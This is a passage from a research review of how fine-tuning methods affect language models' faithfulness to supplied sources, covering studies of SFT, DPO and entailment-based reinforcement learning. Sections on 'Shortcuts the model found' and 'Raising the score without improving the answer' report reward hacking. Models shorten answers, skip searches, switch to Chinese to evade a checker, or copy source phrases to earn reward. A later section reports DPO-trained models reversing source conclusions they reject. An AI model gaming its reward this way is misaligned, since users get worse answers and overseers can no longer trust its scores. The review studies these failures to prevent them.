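Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three more recent models in *Rewired or Gated?*. They supplied false facts either as a single sentence, such as the claim that Messi plays basketball, or as a longer passage, such as a description of his basketball career. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version followed the source, with the base version first.

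| Model | Single sentence | Longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

The instruction-tuned versions were much more sceptical of a bare claim but nearly as willing to believe a detailed passage. Public instruction-tuned models usually go through other training besides SFT, so these figures can't isolate the effect of SFT. Rejecting a false claim is often sensible, and Pandere and colleagues regard it as the right response here. The same scepticism could be a fault in summarising a medical record, because clinical notes consist largely of bare claims.

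Models seem to keep their ability to follow the source after tuning. Pandere and colleagues identified the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that most affect whether a model follows its source. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Suppressing five of them in the base models cut the share of cases in which the model followed the source by 31 to 83 percentage points.

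*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source in 94 to 100 percent of cases where it conflicted with their memory. Current models therefore do not generally rely heavily on memory, although they can when the source is very short.

### Chat markers and attention

The format of the prompt can also weaken a model's use of a source. Chat models usually receive text marked to show which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long irrelevant text, then asked the models for the information in that sentence.

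Most of the instruction-tuned models made more errors than their base versions when the prompt included the markers. Without the markers they made far fewer, and some did better than their base versions. The models could still find the sentence, but the markers made them less likely to do so. The markers also reduced the models' attention to the user's text.

Wang and colleagues then increased that attention by hand. Llama-2-13B-Chat had found 92.1 percent of the key words with the markers and 95.8 percent without them. The adjustment raised the score with the markers to 93.8 percent, so reduced attention explains only part of the loss. The adjustment also slightly lowered the model's score on a test that requires calculations with facts from a passage.

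Their explanation, which resembles that of Goyal, Baek and colleagues, is that many training answers hardly depend on what the user wrote, so the model learns to give less weight to text marked as the user's. Wang and colleagues measured how much attention a small fine-tuned model gave to the user's text as it processed each example response. By their main threshold, only 10 to 23 percent of the responses in three common instruction datasets depended on that text.

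Wang and colleagues kept all the training examples and added a special token to the prompts of those whose responses depend on supplied text. Users can add the same token when they want the model to concentrate on the text they supply. In tests with three models and three datasets, accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On the hidden-sentence test, Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT conversations improved the most, from finding 34 percent of the key words to 70 percent. The same model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, although ratings rose in six of the nine combinations.

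Like the tests with false sources, these tests check only whether the answer contains the right words, but their results affect how to compare models before and after SFT. If only the fine-tuned model gets chat markers in its prompt, the markers may cause part of any fall in support. Running the fine-tuned model with and without the markers would show how much.

### Learning new facts

Training examples can also do harm when they contain facts that are new to the model. The experiments on this are closed-book, so they measure factual accuracy rather than whether a source supports the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked models simple questions, such as the capital of a country, with many different prompts. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They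 then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested them on known facts left out of the training data.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93 percent as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

| Training | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts correct (%) |
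|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts, all weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known and unknown facts, attention weights only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Known facts only, all weights | none in training | 95.8 |

Training only the attention weights avoided the damage, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation worked better. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. For the rest of the training, they penalized the model whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT.

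The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below the model's starting point and 7.4 points below the highest value in any run.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. A million facts about places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points. The same number of facts about random identifiers cut it by no more than 4. Running out of room for facts would not produce such a difference, so the new facts must interfere mainly with facts about similar names. Kaplan and colleagues model the interference as

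$$\text{push on the old fact} \propto \eta\,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the model's internal representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. The formula predicts which names cause more forgetting but not how much.

Dang, Hu and colleagues found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that similar wording matters too. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a model about some of them before SFT. When every SFT question about an attribute was about people the model hadn't been taught, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it already knew. In reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on questions with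 similar wording, even when they had a different meaning, and by 6 to 7 points on questions with different wording.

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to reduced attention to the person's name. That can't fully explain the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose questions about random identifiers asked for the same kind of information but did little harm. Both accounts may be partly right, since the people Dang and colleagues invented also had realistic names. Dang and colleagues largely repaired the damage by ending training with familiar facts, even when these were only a small part of the data.

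Lee and colleagues trained models on false answers and found that supplying the new fact in the prompt reduced the problem. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) similarly reports that facts conflicting with the model's existing knowledge did much less harm when GPT-3.5 wrote out the knowledge needed for each training answer and the researchers added it to the prompt. So if a doctor's example letter mentions a detail missing from the patient's record, adding it to the source could stop the example from teaching the model to make unsupported additions and make the model less likely to memorise the detail.

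### Facts that a model knows but doesn't give

A wrong closed-book answer doesn't always mean the model has lost the fact. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, with answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent, yet scores on multiple-choice questions about other subjects rose slightly. When Chen and colleagues tested the same TriviaQA facts with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, only the open-ended answers got much worse.

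The researchers then read 300 answers to questions that the model had got right only before fine-tuning. Of these, 77 percent were marked wrong because they were too long or in the wrong format. When four example questions and answers were added to the prompt, the model got 90 percent of the 300 questions right. It had learned to explain its answers, and the exact-match score counted the explanations as errors. Entailment scores have the same problem when SFT changes a model's style.

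Format is less likely to explain the main result of Kaplan and colleagues, because their training and test questions had the same format and training on known facts alone did no harm. But it could explain some of the factual losses in other studies of specialist models, including the small losses in SciFactCheck.

Chen and colleagues tried to preserve the model's ability to answer by keeping its predictions on 10,000 Wikipedia passages close to those of the original model during the medical training. This raised exact matches from 44.0 to 51.6 percent, well short of the original model's 65.0 percent. Simply training on the same passages lowered exact matches to 32.9 percent.

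A fall in closed-book accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model uses a source. Lee and colleagues trained models with passages, which made them worse at answering without a passage but better with one. A hospital that tested its fine-tuned models only on medical exam questions, without sources, could therefore reject the model that would summarise patient records most faithfully.

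## Training that rewards entailment or preferred answers

Unlike SFT, some training methods can score the model's own answers against the source. If imitation itself keeps models from learning to use their sources, these methods should produce better-supported text than SFT.

### From a score to a training signal

Researchers first tried these rewards on summaries. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) presented a model trained with one reward for including the important points and another for entailment. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded summaries that followed from their articles. They warned that the summaries might become less informative or copy more of the article text.

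EvidenceRL raised grounding by using an NLI score as part of the reward in GRPO, which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the mean reward $\bar{R}$ for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. This training needs no example answer, and a supported answer can earn the full reward in any wording.

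Preference optimisation uses the scores to choose pairs instead, as in Hybrid-DPO. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $a^+$ and rejected answer $a^-$, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+ \mid x)}{p_0(a^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a^- \mid x)}{p_0(a^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as training makes $a^+$ more probable relative to $a^-$ than it was under $p_0$.

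### Raising the score without improving the answer

Suppose a doctor taking over Mr Hall's care asks for a summary of his note, and the reward is the mean entailment score. The model writes four answers. One copies only the sentence "His ECG showed atrial fibrillation." The other three reword the whole note, including that he takes no anticoagulants, which the doctor needs to know because atrial fibrillation can cause strokes. All four answers are fully supported, but NLI models tend to score copied text higher. In this example, the copied sentence scores 0.99 and the complete summaries score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88.

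The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is about 0.042, so $A_i$ is 1.7 for the copied sentence and −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0 for the complete summaries. Training would therefore make all three complete summaries less likely. Even if the copied sentence scored only 0.93, its $A_i$ would still be 1.4, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would also be smaller.

Multiplying entailment by the share of important facts covered would rank the complete summary above the copied sentence. If the note contains three such facts and the copied sentence covers one, the sentence would score 0.33, while the summary would keep its score of 0.90. But a copy of the whole note would score 0.99, so the reward would also have to favour brevity or rewording.

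Padding a summary can also hide an error. The summary with the unsupported blood-pressure sentence and the false warfarin sentence had a mean entailment of 0.35. If the model adds two sentences copied from the note, each scoring 0.99, the mean rises to 0.61. It rises this much even if one of the copied sentences is "He takes no anticoagulants", which contradicts the warfarin sentence.

Ramprasad and Wallace found this weakness in most of the scorers they tested. When they added random source sentences to summaries that contained errors, the scores often rose at least as much as when people corrected the errors. The added sentences had little effect on a scorer based on GPT-4o-mini. All the scorers, including that one, did much worse on summaries where surface features such as word overlap suggested the wrong verdict.

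Such errors matter more in training than in evaluation. An evaluator scoring finished summaries encounters some of them by chance, but reinforcement learning makes every high-scoring answer more likely, including those that score high by mistake.

### Four checkers for medical answers

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in a system that answers health questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, can search PubMed abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles before it answers. A checker then splits the answer into claims and labels each one as entailed by, contradicted by or neutral to the retrieved passages. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 1,513 questions and tested it on 1,479 others.

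The reward is

$$R = b\,(1 + \phi) + P$$

where $b$, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of exact match with a reference answer (58 percent), word overlap with it (25 percent) and a length score (17 percent). The support term $\phi$ averages over the claims, counting the checker's confidence as positive for an entailed claim, zero for a neutral one and negative, multiplied by 1.5, for a contradicted one. $P$ is a penalty for badly formatted or very short answers.

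Ji and colleagues multiply $b$ by the support term so that a wrong answer can't get a high reward just for being supported. The length score weakens this protection. The model's answers ran to 200–400 characters and the references to over 500, so exact matches must have been rare, and word overlap averaged only about 0.2. An irrelevant answer with no word overlap gets the full length score at 80 characters. If the passages entail all of it, its reward is 0.167 × 2, or 0.333. This is slightly more than the reward for a relevant answer with an overlap of 0.2, half its claims entailed and the other half neutral, which gets 0.217 × 1.5, or 0.325.

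The researchers kept the reward formula and changed only the checker. They tried four:

- a classifier trained on MedNLI
- Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, which chose the label it gave the highest probability
- the same Meditron checker, with GPT-4o-mini splitting the answer into claims
- GPT-4o-mini for both steps

The table shows how closely the trained models' answers resembled the doctors' reference answers in meaning (BERTScore, where higher is closer) and the share of claims labelled as entailed.

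| Checker in the reward | BERTScore | Claims entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.538 | not measured |
| MedNLI classifier | 0.600 | 54.0 |
| Meditron | 0.599 | 80.1 |
| Meditron with GPT-4o-mini | 0.565 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 86.1 |

Meditron labelled at least 97 percent of claims neutral during training. When every claim is neutral, $\phi$ is 0 for every answer and the checker doesn't affect which answers become more likely. Yet this model's answers resembled the doctors' as closely as any. So the improvement in BERTScore over the untrained model can't be evidence that rewarding entailment helps. Ji and colleagues attribute it mostly to the model learning to finish its answers in the required format.

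The 80.1 percent score for that model comes from GPT-4o-mini, because Meditron classified none of the model's claims as entailed. The model rewarded by GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1 percent with the same judge. A working entailment reward therefore added about 6 points on this scale, even though GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the score.

The 54.0 percent is probably on a different scale from the 80.1 percent. In another run, Ji and colleagues kept the checking step but removed its reward, which should have much the same effect as a checker that labels everything neutral. They report 34.5 percent support for that run, far below 80.1, so a stricter judge probably scored it, most likely the MedNLI classifier. If so, rewarding the classifier's verdicts clearly raised support, from 34.5 to 54.0 percent, but the same classifier measured the gain.

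The two runs without a working entailment reward also differed in BERTScore, at 0.576 and 0.599. That difference is larger than the one between the runs that used the MedNLI classifier and GPT-4o-mini as checkers. Ji and colleagues trained each version only once, so the table doesn't show which checker leads to better answers.

### Shortcuts the model found

When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances of a contradiction. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the trained model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker marked the reply as fully supported.

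Each remedy led to another shortcut:

| Change to the training | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| Penalty for short or badly formatted answers | Answered 98 percent of questions without searching |
| Small bonus for searching | Searched again, but shortened its answers to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, depending on the question | Wrote 64 percent of its answers in Chinese |
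| Instruction to answer in English | Wrote in English |

The checker probably found no contradictions in the Chinese answers because its prompt was designed for English. After all four changes, the model's BERTScore was 0.601, the same as the MedNLI version's without them.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker that accepts a moderate share of claims is a safer reward than one that accepts most of them. Their other results make this doubtful. When they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with the MedNLI classifier, support was 85.3 percent and the model did not use these shortcuts. The larger model trained with that classifier never searched on a separate set of 85 questions, so a moderate checker did not reliably prevent search avoidance either.

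Two conditions for a useful entailment reward are better supported. First, the checker's verdicts have to vary across the answers the model actually writes. Meditron had reached 81 percent accuracy on an NLI test in a different set-up, but that accuracy did not help when nearly all its verdicts were neutral. Second, the checker has to receive enough of the evidence. When the limit on retrieved text rose from 256 to 768 tokens, the share of claims Meditron accepted rose from 0 to 36 percent.

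Doubling the weight on the MedNLI classifier's verdicts lowered support from 54 to 32 percent, and halving the weight also lowered it, to 46 percent. Each setting was run only once, so some of this may be chance. Anyone training with such a reward should at least track answer length and the number of searches, because the entailment score stayed good while the answers got worse.

Ji and colleagues did not train a version with SFT for comparison, so their experiment shows how an entailment reward can fail but not whether it works better than SFT.

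### Short answers that a program can check

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on the same questions. Its method, CANOE, uses no NLI model in its reward.

They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about them. This produced 10,000 questions of four kinds. In the first, the passage states the answer directly. The second requires the model to combine up to four facts. The third mixes in unrelated passages, and the fourth includes a false fact, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong.

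For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then an answer in full sentences, then an answer of a few words. It earns one point for each of these:

- The short answer matches the known answer exactly.
- The model can still find the correct short answer when its own long answer replaces the passage.
- The output has the required format.

If the passage says that Super Mario comes from Japan, the short answer "Japan" and the long answer "Super Mario originated from Japan" both earn a point. A long answer that added an invented date would also earn the point, because it still contains the correct short answer. The reward therefore trains the model to include the right information but doesn't directly penalize unsupported additions.

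The table compares CANOE with SFT on the same 10,000 questions and with two kinds of preference optimisation. The long-answer score is the share of responses in which MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model, classified every statement as supported. It is averaged over news summaries, simplified texts and long answers to questions. The short-answer score is the share of responses that contain the passage's answer when the passage includes false facts.

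| Training | Llama-3-8B, long (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, long (%) | Llama-3-8B, short (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.6 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| SFT on short answers | 63.9 | 54.6 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| Preference pairs of short answers | 67.5 | 58.8 | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| Preference pairs of news summaries | 70.1 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 47.9 |
| CANOE | 74.6 | 74.6 | 80.9 | 75.2 |

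After SFT, both models followed false passages more often in short answers, but their long answers were less well supported. CANOE improved both short and long answers. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the long answers higher after CANOE training than before, by 15 points out of 100 for Llama and 8 for Qwen, so the models didn't gain support by writing uselessly short replies. The gain also can't come from learning MiniCheck's errors, because MiniCheck wasn't used in training.

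This result may not show that reinforcement learning beats imitation, because the SFT examples contained only short answers, whereas CANOE made the models practise long ones. Si and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only the short answer. The Llama model got better at short answers, but the quality rating of its long answers fell from 64 to 24. Asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, it replied, "Comedy clubs." It had learned to copy a phrase from the source whatever the instruction. The researchers gave no faithfulness score for this version because such replies make the score meaningless.

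The choice of questions also affected the result. When Si and colleagues replaced the passages containing false facts with passages containing true ones, the Llama model's long-answer score fell from 74.6 to 69.7. Like SFT, reinforcement learning seems to work better when the model can't answer from memory.

### When later training reduces support

Developers of chat models usually follow SFT with preference optimisation, mostly to make answers more helpful and safer rather than better supported by their sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects summaries of claims that the model rejects.

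They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about a large study. The two documents in a pair differ only in the study's conclusion, which models accept in one (such as that the Earth orbits the Sun) and reject in the other (such as that the Sun orbits the Earth). Other pairs concern vaccines, social stereotypes, mathematics and contested political questions. Each model had to summarise every document in one sentence.

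A language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged whether each summary reported the conclusion as written. A summary could add a separate note of disagreement and still count as faithful. The gap in the table is the percentage of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the percentage for rejected ones. The last column shows results after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

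| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled in every model after DPO, and reinforcement learning narrowed it only slightly. Nearly all the change came from rejected claims. In Tulu-3 70B, the share of rejected claims that were summarised faithfully fell from 93 to 66 percent.

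The judge also counted a summary as unfaithful if it said a study "claims" something where the document said "confirmed". Many entailment tests would accept that wording, so the gap doesn't measure only support. But softer wording doesn't explain the rise after DPO, because outright contradictions of the source also rose. On health misinformation, false science and stereotypes, Tulu-3 70B stated the opposite of the document's conclusion, without any warning, in 6 percent of summaries after SFT and 47 percent after DPO.

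The judge seems reliable for this task, since its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful matched the majority view of five people on all 100 sampled outputs. The documents are a bigger reason for caution, because half of them state claims chosen to conflict with the model's beliefs or its safety training. On contested questions, where the models had no firm view, the gap was close to zero. Mr Hall's note would rarely provoke this behaviour. On 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, models almost never reversed a claim and mostly softened it instead.

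Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data causes the problem because it marks faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. To test the role of safety data, they trained their own models on the Tulu-3 data with and without the safety examples. Removing those examples reduced the gap after DPO from 40 to 33 points on the safety topics, but only from 21.8 to 20.2 points overall, so safety data explains only part of the problem.

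A more informative experiment repeated the DPO stage of Tulu-3 8B on 1,119 new pairs in which the faithful summary was preferred. These figures come from a slightly different prompt, so the original DPO gap differs from the one above.

| Version of Tulu-3 8B | Accepted claims, faithful (%) | Rejected claims, faithful (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.7 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| After the original DPO | 95.7 | 74.1 | 21.6 |
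| After DPO with faithful summaries preferred | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 |

Training on the new preferences avoided most of the damage. The gap was still wider than after SFT, but mainly because the model got better at reporting claims it accepts. Its performance on rejected claims was only 1.7 points below the SFT model's. The original DPO dataset was probably much larger, so some of the damage it did may have come from more training. Zahraei and colleagues didn't check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

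### The method or the reward

On this evidence, what the training rewards matters more than the training method. GRPO taught the same Llama model to write well-supported long answers under one reward and to give short replies such as "Comedy clubs" under another. DPO left Tulu-3 8B with a gap of 22 points or 11, depending on which summaries the training data marked as preferred. In the CANOE comparison, training on preference pairs of news summaries improved long answers, while training on pairs of short answers barely improved them, although both sets of pairs favoured faithful text.

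SFT can also benefit from better-chosen examples. RESET raised support scores by fine-tuning a model on its own best-scored answers with the ordinary imitation loss. The selection of examples took the source into account, although the loss still did not measure whether the source supported the output.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over SFT because it corrects mistakes the model actually makes, while SFT only gives the model answers to copy. The size of this advantage is still unknown because none of these studies gave both methods the same entailment signal. A fair test would score one set of a model's answers, then train three copies of the model: one by SFT on the best answers, one by DPO on the best and worst, and one by GRPO with the same scorer. People who don't know which copy wrote which answer would then check the claims against the sources.
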